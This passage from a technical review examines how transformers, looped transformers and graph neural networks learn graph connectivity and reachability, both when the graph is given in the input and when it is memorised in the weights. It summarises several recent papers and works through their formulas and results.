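None of this explains what happens when a block runs for more loops than it did in training. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, by Huitao Yang, Jianhao Huang, Zixuan Wang and Baharan Mirzasoleiman (October 2026), gives an exact answer for a simplified network that predicts the whole connectivity matrix of an undirected graph.

The input is a matrix P that describes a random walk:

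P = I − (D − A) / (2d).

A is the adjacency matrix without self-loops, D is now the diagonal matrix of vertex degrees, and d is the largest degree (or 1 if there are no edges). At each step, a walker stays put with probability at least 1/2 and otherwise moves to a neighbour. On a path, a walker at an inner vertex stays with probability 1/2 and moves each way with probability 1/4. Row i of Pᵐ gives the probability that a walker starting at i is at each vertex after m steps. As m grows, the walker becomes equally likely to be at any vertex in its component, and this uniform distribution is the training target.

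The block has two weight matrices, W and V. With N for an operation that scales each row to sum to 1, one loop computes

H_(t+1) = N[(H_t W H_tᵀ) H_t V], starting from H₀ = P.

Each loop triples the number of steps, as each layer does in the disentangled transformer.

The training distribution treats all vertex numberings alike. If W and V start out with the same symmetry, gradient descent preserves it, much as in the analysis by Ye and colleagues. Let E be the matrix whose N² entries all equal 1/N, for a graph of N vertices, and let F = I − E. The weights then have the form W = aF + bE and V = cF + dE, where d is now just a coefficient. With positive coefficients, the output depends on them only through the single number γ = ac/(bd). After t loops, the state is

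H_t = u Pᵐ + (1 − u) E, where m = 3ᵗ and u = γ^((m − 1)/2).

The first part carries information about the graph. The second spreads weight evenly over all vertices, whether or not a path joins them. At γ = 1, the second part is zero and the block computes the random walk exactly.

Training usually settles below 1. After the K loops used in training, the walker is often still too close to its starting point, and adding some even background brings the output nearer to the target. The background also puts weight on disconnected pairs, which the loss penalises. Let κ be the average number of components minus one, and let δ be the average squared error left after 3ᴷ steps of the pure walk. The loss is then

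½[κ(1 − u)² + δu²],

which is smallest at u = κ/(κ + δ). The optimum is therefore

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3ᴷ − 1)).

Huitao Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to this value. A block that cannot finish the task in K loops therefore learns a small, permanent bias towards predicting that everything is connected.

### Too few loops and too many

Suppose K = 3 and the residual ratio δ/κ is 0.1, roughly what training on paths of seven or eight vertices would leave. Then γ = 1.1^(−1/13), or about 0.993. Although γ is very close to 1, every loop raises it to a higher power, so the weight of the graph part falls from 0.91 after three loops to about 0.07 after six.

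To read off an answer, the network computes the score H_ij / √(H_ii H_jj) and predicts a connection if it exceeds 1/2. Applying the formula to a graph of two separate 16-vertex paths gives these scores:

| Loops | Steps of the walk | Weight of the graph part | Score for the two ends of one path | Highest score for a disconnected pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
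| 5 | 243 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The block gives the right answer for every pair only with five loops. With fewer, it misses connections. The ends of a path are 15 edges apart, and a walker could cover that distance in 27 steps but rarely does, because it keeps turning back. With six loops, the even background dominates and the block wrongly reports the two paths as connected.

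Easier training graphs widen this window. In the researchers' experiment, the block trained with three loops on eight separate paths of four vertices and was tested on a graph of two 16-vertex paths. With six loops, it recovered every label. With too few it missed connections, and with too many it predicted connections that did not exist. On the four-vertex training paths, 27 steps nearly complete the computation, so δ/κ is only about 0.0002 and the graph part still has a weight of 0.99 after six loops. By the formula, five to ten loops should work here.

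The researchers also prove a guaranteed range for any test graph. If s is the size of its largest component and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of P below 1, which measures how slowly the walk spreads, then T loops are enough and not too many whenever

ln(3s)/(−ln ρ) < 3ᵀ < 1 + (3ᴷ − 1) ln(1 + N/s)/ln(1 + δ/κ).

The guarantee is conservative. For the two 16-vertex paths, it covers six to ten loops but not five. On random graphs of 128 vertices, accuracy also rose and then fell as loops were added, and the range of loop counts that worked was wider than the guaranteed range. Training with more loops widened this range further.

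The choice of training graphs matters at least as much as the number of loops. In a larger experiment with 8,192 vertices, the researchers trained blocks with five loops on paths of different lengths. For each block, they picked the number of test loops that worked best.

| Length of training paths | Longest path solved |
|---|---|
| 13 | 1,000 |
| 21 | 96 |
| 34 | 56 |
| 56 | 31 |
| 93 | 32 |

The block trained on the longest paths could not solve even paths of that length. As with the shortcut that Ye and colleagues found, examples beyond the network's range strengthened a rule that predicts connections that don't exist. Training with more loops fixed this. With six loops, training on 13-vertex paths was enough to solve paths of 4,096 vertices, the longest tested.

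More training loops also make optimisation harder. When γ starts at about 0.96, the graph part has a weight of less than one in a million after six loops, so the gradient nearly disappears. Blocks with up to four training loops converged from this starting point, but those with six or eight stayed near their initial loss, even with separately tuned learning rates. With a different optimiser and ten times the smaller of two compute budgets, six loops worked but eight still failed.

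Starting with γ at 0.999 removed the problem, but such a block already solves harder graphs before any training. If W and V are identity matrices, γ is exactly 1, and the untrained block never predicts a connection that doesn't exist. The experiments on long paths and random graphs started from those weights. They therefore measure how much training degrades a correct rule, and are poor evidence that gradient descent can discover one.

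### How much depends on the simplifications

The network has linear attention, which uses the raw scores without softmax. It has no feed-forward layer and no residual connection, which would add a layer's input to its output. It receives the graph as a matrix P, in a form that already suits the algorithm. The theory also assumes symmetric starting weights and gradients averaged over the whole training distribution.

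The missing nonlinearity may explain much of the upper limit. In the construction by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, a threshold erases false entries after every step, so they never accumulate. The simplified block has nothing to remove its background, which grows with each loop. Looping therefore does not necessarily impose an upper limit.

Looped transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers do have limits in practice, though for different reasons. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two kinds of looped transformer to follow a list of up to 11 relations from one entity to another. Both reused the learned step on longer lists. In one, a fixed position held the current entity while attention moved along the list by one relation per loop.

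That model also marked which relations it had already used. When the researchers overwrote the state of the fourteenth relation with its later, "used" state, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4 per cent. Adding back a vector direction estimated from earlier positions restored accuracy to its normal level of 93.8 per cent. On much longer lists, these signals faded, and errors persisted because the models seldom corrected them. The task involves no choice between branches, so it tests repetition more than search.

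### Passing messages only along edges

Graph neural networks (GNNs) build the graph into the architecture, so they do not have to find the edges in a shuffled list. Each vertex has a vector and, in each layer, receives messages only from its neighbours. All vertices use the same weights, so their numbering makes no difference.

Under this restriction, information takes at least nine layers to travel from one end of the ten-vertex chain to the other, whereas path merging needs four. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky use an earlier theorem to show that the depth GNNs need to solve connectivity grows as a power of the graph's size, while transformers need only logarithmic depth. Attention lets distant vertices exchange information directly, in effect rewiring the graph at each layer. *Best of Both Worlds* (2024) derives similar limits for recurrent networks and for transformers whose attention covers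 only a local window.

A GNN's restrictions help most when data is scarce. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues found that GNNs beat a small transformer on connectivity when the models were trained on 1,000 graphs, but the transformer beat all the GNNs when they were trained on 100,000. A pretrained transformer nearly solved the task after fine-tuning on 1,000 graphs.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, combines loops with this restriction. A mask lets each vertex attend only to itself and its neighbours, so information moves one edge per loop. The network trained on questions with paths of one to five edges, using five to eight loops. At test time it answered questions with paths of up to eight edges perfectly if it ran at least as many loops as the path had edges, but its accuracy fell to chance with one loop fewer.

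Extra loops rarely reduce accuracy, because a gate mixes each new state with the previous one and initially keeps 88 per cent of the old state. At ten edges, accuracy fell to chance no matter how long the network ran. Doubling the network's width raised accuracy to 84 per cent, so the mask did not cause the failure.

The wider network also learned a shortcut when Chen graded its answer after every loop instead of only at the end. It then scored 65 to 69 per cent on 12-edge questions after a single loop, when no information could have travelled that far, presumably by guessing from clues such as vertex degrees. This version never did better than chance at ten edges.

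### Training on 8 vertices and testing on 24

Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, measured how much built-in structure helps on larger graphs. They trained networks on 16,384 undirected random graphs of 8 vertices to predict whether a path joins two given vertices, then tested them on graphs of up to 24 vertices. Half of the answers were "yes". The table gives averages over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

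| Method | Parameters | Accuracy, 8 vertices | Accuracy, 24 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | None | 100% | 100% |
| GNN, 4 layers | 58,113 | 99.97 ± 0.06% | 95.48 ± 0.80% |
| GNN, 8 layers | Not stated | 99.98 ± 0.03% | 96.03 ± 1.80% |
| Dense network | 252,673 | 97.79 ± 0.81% | 73.05 ± 3.61% |

The dense network receives the adjacency matrix as one long list of numbers and has separate weights for each entry. It lost 25 percentage points on the larger graphs, while the four-layer GNN lost between four and five. Doubling the GNN's depth made no clear difference.

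The comparison makes the dense network look weaker than it is. Every input had room for 24 vertices, but the entries for the last 16 were always zero during training, so the weights attached to them received no training signal. The goal was always the graph's last vertex, so in a 24-vertex graph all of the goal's edges entered through those untrained weights.

The larger graphs were also denser, because the researchers drew the chance of an edge between two vertices from the same range at every size. Before they balanced the answers, this gives an average of about 1.4 edges per vertex at 8 vertices and 4.6 at 24. Distances therefore grew much less than the number of vertices. Patel and Soltanalian did not test a transformer, which uses the same weights for every token and so lies between the dense network and the GNN.

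### Is the architecture the cause of failure?

These experiments support a limited version of the claim that the architecture is at fault. In Chen's comparison, an ordinary fixed-depth transformer with about four times as many parameters as the looped one matched its perfect score on paths of up to five edges. It scored 77 per cent at six edges and no better than chance from eight onwards. Separate weights for each layer did not prevent it from learning the distances in its training data, but it generalised only one edge beyond them. The network that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads up to 12 similarly failed a few steps beyond its training range.

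Looped transformers still depend on their training data. The same block, trained with the same number of loops, can solve paths of 1,000 vertices or only 32, depending on the data. It is also unknown whether looping would help with the other failure that Saparov and colleagues reported, that fewer runs converged as the graphs grew. Training looped and ordinary transformers on the same balanced next-vertex problems would test both.

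A GNN or an adjacency mask works only if someone specifies which vertices are neighbours before the computation begins. In ordinary text, finding the relevant facts and connecting them is a large part of the problem, as the missed edges in R1's reasoning suggest.

A test of Chen's looped network without the mask shows how much the mask contributed. The task was a related one about family relations, with the facts given as shuffled sentences. The network trained on chains of two to five relations and reached 82 per cent accuracy on chains of five. Accuracy was still above chance at six and seven relations, but close to chance by nine. A fixed-depth transformer with four times as many parameters did about as well, so without the graph, looping saved parameters but brought no clear gain in accuracy.

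## Graphs memorised in the weights

In Roy and Saparov's version of the task, networks have to learn the graph from yes-or-no answers about pairs of its vertices, without being given the graph itself. The networks had four layers and between 32 and 1,024 learned numbers for each vertex. The graphs had 50 to 800 vertices, and Roy and Saparov ran each setting with ten random seeds.

The researchers held out some ordered pairs of vertices as a test set and trained on all the others. The test set contained connected pairs more than one edge apart, the same pairs in reverse order, and 40 pairs with no path in either direction. The number of connected pairs is 40 in the paper's text but 20 in its pseudocode. A graph of 100 vertices has 9,900 ordered pairs, so training covers more than 98 per cent of the answers and the network has to infer the rest.

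### Answering by position

The experiments use two kinds of graph, grids and sets of separate chains. In a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices numbered from 0 to 99, the two digits of each number serve as coordinates, and each edge raises one digit by 1. Vertex 37 has edges to 38 and 47. It can reach 59, because neither digit decreases, but not 62, because the second digit would have to decrease from 7 to 2. The network's input doesn't contain these digits, since each vertex is an arbitrary token.

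Roy and Saparov call a graph a k-dimensional grid graph if every vertex v can be given k coordinates Ψ(v) such that

v is reachable from u exactly when Ψ(v)ᵢ − Ψ(u)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every i from 1 to k.

A network that learned such coordinates could answer any question with k comparisons, however long the path. The definition also covers graphs that don't look like grids. The Alice graph, for example, fits in two dimensions:

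| Vertex | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 4) |
| Mammal | (2, 1) |
| Warm-blooded | (3, 5) |
| Can shiver | (4, 6) |
| Fur | (5, 2) |
| Sheds | (6, 3) |

The difference from "mammal" to "can shiver" is (2, 5), so a path exists. From "fur" to "can shiver", the difference is (−1, 4), so no path exists.

Two separate chains, A → B → C and D → E → F, cannot be placed on a single line in this way. Of any two points on a line, one is at least as far along as the other, so the rule would imply a path between B and E in at least one direction, although none exists.

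For this reason, Roy and Saparov expected separate chains to be hard to learn. But two dimensions are enough for any number of chains. For these two, the coordinates could be A (0, 3), B (1, 4), C (2, 5), D (3, 0), E (4, 1) and F (5, 2). Both coordinates rise along each chain, but from any node in one chain to any node in the other, one coordinate rises and the other falls. Ten separate chains are therefore a two-dimensional grid graph by the paper's definition, so the number of dimensions cannot explain why they would be harder to learn than an ordinary two-dimensional grid.

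### Results on grids and chains

The table shows the results for 100 vertices and 256 learned numbers per vertex. The paper describes most accuracies in words or plots. The counts of connected pairs follow from how the paper's generators build the graphs.

| Graph | Connected pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1-dimensional grid (one chain) | 4,950 | Close to 100% |
| 2-dimensional grid | 2,925 | Close to 100% |
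| 3-dimensional grid | 2,150 | Slightly below one dimension |
| 4-dimensional grid | 1,560 | Slightly below one dimension |
| 5-dimensional grid | 1,418 | Far below one dimension |
| 5 chains | 950 | Close to 100% |
| 10 chains | 450 | About 80% |
| 15 chains | 270 | Lower than for 10 |
| 20 chains | 200 | Lower than for 15 |

Most of the test answers are "no", so an accuracy of 80 per cent is worse than it looks. A network that always answered "no" would score 83 per cent with the numbers in the pseudocode, or 75 per cent if 40 pairs were connected.

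For ten chains, accuracy rose from about 60 per cent with 50 vertices to 80 per cent with 100, and was close to 100 per cent from 200 upwards. Roy and Saparov attribute the improvement to the larger number of training pairs. The test split adds to this effect because it removes the same number of pairs from every graph. The 50-vertex graph has only 60 connected pairs more than one edge apart, so the split removes a third or two thirds of them, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for 200 vertices.

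The number of examples is probably not the whole explanation. Five chains have fewer connected pairs than the five-dimensional grid, yet the networks did better on the chains. The chains fit in two dimensions, while the grid needs at least four, which supports the idea that low-dimensional graphs are easier to learn.

### Larger networks and larger graphs

In the from-scratch experiments with the graph in the input, larger graphs were harder to learn and wider networks brought no visible benefit. When the graph is in the weights, larger graphs are easier to learn or no harder. Accuracy on two-dimensional grids stayed close to 100 per cent from 50 to 800 vertices, and accuracy on higher-dimensional grids approached that level when the number of vertices rose from 100 to 400. Accuracy also rose sharply at 400 vertices for graphs with 10, 15 and 20 chains.

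The difference comes from the number of examples available. A generator can keep producing new graphs, but a single graph of n vertices provides only n(n − 1) examples, one for each ordered pair of distinct vertices, and the only way to get more is to add vertices.

Widening the networks lowered the test loss on two-dimensional grids. On ten chains, it raised the test loss and did not improve test accuracy, although training accuracy was almost perfect. This suggests that the wider networks memorised the training answers. Going from 256 to 1,024 numbers per vertex also helped little on the higher-dimensional grids.

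Depth matters less when the graph is memorised in the weights than when it is given in the input. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write paths through a fixed graph of 100 to 500 vertices. They prove that one layer with one attention head is enough if the model's vectors have about as many entries as the graph has vertices. In their experiments, increasing the number of layers from one to six improved accuracy slightly at most. With 120-entry vectors, one-layer networks did well on the smaller graphs, but even six-layer networks did poorly on the largest.

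### Whether this is search

A network that compares stored positions does not search the graph when it answers. Accuracy alone cannot show that a network works this way, and Roy and Saparov did not examine the positions their networks learned.

Comparing near and distant pairs of nodes is one way to test whether a network follows edges or compares positions. Distant pairs should be harder if it follows edges, because they need more steps, but easier if it compares positions, because their positions differ more.

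Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, made this comparison for a single chain. Singh trained one-layer transformers only on which of two neighbouring items came first, in orders of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested them on pairs further apart. This is a harder test of inference than filling in a few missing answers, because training included no distant pairs. The networks generalised to these pairs, and their confidence grew with the distance between the items. The learned vectors also lay roughly along a line in the correct order. For 15 items, the correlation between an item's rank and its position on that line was 0.96.

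Singh explains the line by weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Let sᵢ be an item's position along the direction that the network reads, and suppose that neighbours must be at least γ apart. The shortest vectors that satisfy this have no component in any other direction, and their positions are

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i from 0 to N − 1.

Training only on neighbours therefore gives the correct order for every pair. This argument applies to the best solution under the penalty, and doesn't show that training reaches that solution or stays there. In the experiments, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs got worse after a peak, and Singh took the measurements at that peak. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody altered the positions to see whether the answers changed.

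Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, first trained transformers to write out reasoning steps about orders given in the input, then fine-tuned them on one fixed order of seven items. Accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the memorised order but fell with distance in new orders given in the input, where distant pairs also needed more written steps. Forty human participants and 15 of 18 large language models showed the same reversal.

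The researchers then erased the direction that encodes rank from the networks' internal vectors. Accuracy on the memorised order fell substantially, but reasoning about orders in the input was largely unaffected. Disabling two attention heads that read the input had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that a transformer can use stored positions for a graph it has memorised and a separate mechanism for a graph in its input. However, the evidence covers only single chains, where every pair is connected in one direction.

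### Path-star graphs in the weights

The path-star graphs on which next-token training failed become learnable when the network memorises one of them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used fixed stars with up to 10,000 arms. A 12-layer transformer learned every edge as a separate pair of vertices, in both directions. For 75 per cent of the arms, it also learned to write the path from start to end. It had to write the paths for the remaining arms having seen only their separate edges.

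The networks reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on graphs with as many as 50,000 vertices. They could succeed even when the path training covered only the first vertex after the start. On the largest stars, a random guess at that vertex would be right one time in 10,000.

The result is surprising if the network stores each edge as a separate fact, because it would then have to trace the arm back from its end with no training signal for the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast two ways of scoring whether u and v are neighbours, where φ(u) is the learned vector for u:

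associative memory: φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v)

geometric memory: φ(u)ᵀ φ(v)

In an associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix W is a table of edges, whereas in a geometric memory the vectors themselves reflect the graph. In the two-armed star from the section on next-token training, if A, B, C and G have similar vectors, the network can choose between A and P by checking which is closer to G, without a chain of lookups.

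The trained vectors fit the geometric account. The vector for the last vertex of an arm was closer to the vector for that arm's first vertex than to those for the first vertices of other arms, even when the arm's path was not in the training data. The same pattern appeared when the network trained only on edges. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, which prevented the pattern from forming in them, the network failed to learn the path task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

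It is unclear why training produces this geometric arrangement. The same architectures can store small graphs as a table of edges, and in a simple network gradient descent found such a table in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. For stars and rings, the table is also about as compact as the geometric arrangement. A simpler model, with no layers between its input and output vectors, provides a partial explanation. Its vectors align with the leading eigenvectors of the graph, which also dominate high powers of the adjacency matrix and therefore carry information about long walks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same tendency, mixed with some associative storage.

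These experiments also bear on the difficulty of separate chains. A path-star graph without its start is a set of separate chains, and the networks arranged thousands of them usefully. But choosing an arm only requires knowing which vertices belong together, while Roy and Saparov's questions also depend on direction, and the product φ(u)ᵀ φ(v) is the same in both directions. The geometric explanation therefore has support for an ordered line in a single chain and for clusters in the arms of a star.

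*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) compares memorised orders of seven images with new orders given in the input. According to a summary by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the networks succeeded with the memorised order but struggled with the new ones.

### Where memorised graphs still cause failures

Learned positions do not always make up for missing examples. ALPINE trained its network on whole paths, each preceded by its start and goal. Suppose the paths include A → B → C and C → D → E, but none from A or B to E. A network that had learned transitivity would infer that B leads to E.

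Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer does not learn this. It scores each possible next vertex by adding one number for the current vertex and another for the goal. If a goal appears in the training data but a vertex never appears as the next step towards it, gradient descent always lowers that vertex's score for that goal. B's score for the goal E therefore falls, even though B leads to E.

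The simplified network has fixed vectors, so it could not have arranged its vertices geometrically. But ordinary transformers with learned vectors had the same difficulty. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these transformers were over 90 per cent accurate when the start or one of its neighbours had appeared on a training path to the goal, but only about 60 per cent accurate for starts one edge further back.

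The successful star experiments differ from these in several ways, including the shape of the graph and the separate training on edges. The reversed edges may be especially important, since networks trained only on forward edges also failed on the large stars. Training on ALPINE's graphs with edges in both directions would test whether the reversed edges explain the different results.

Zhong and colleagues also improved path-finding by changing the training objective so that networks predict several vertices ahead. If the network has already learned that C can lead to E and that B has an edge to C, the loss on the vertex after next can raise B's score for the goal E. The same loss can also make the network learn edges that do not exist, but in their experiments the gain in finding paths outweighed this harm.
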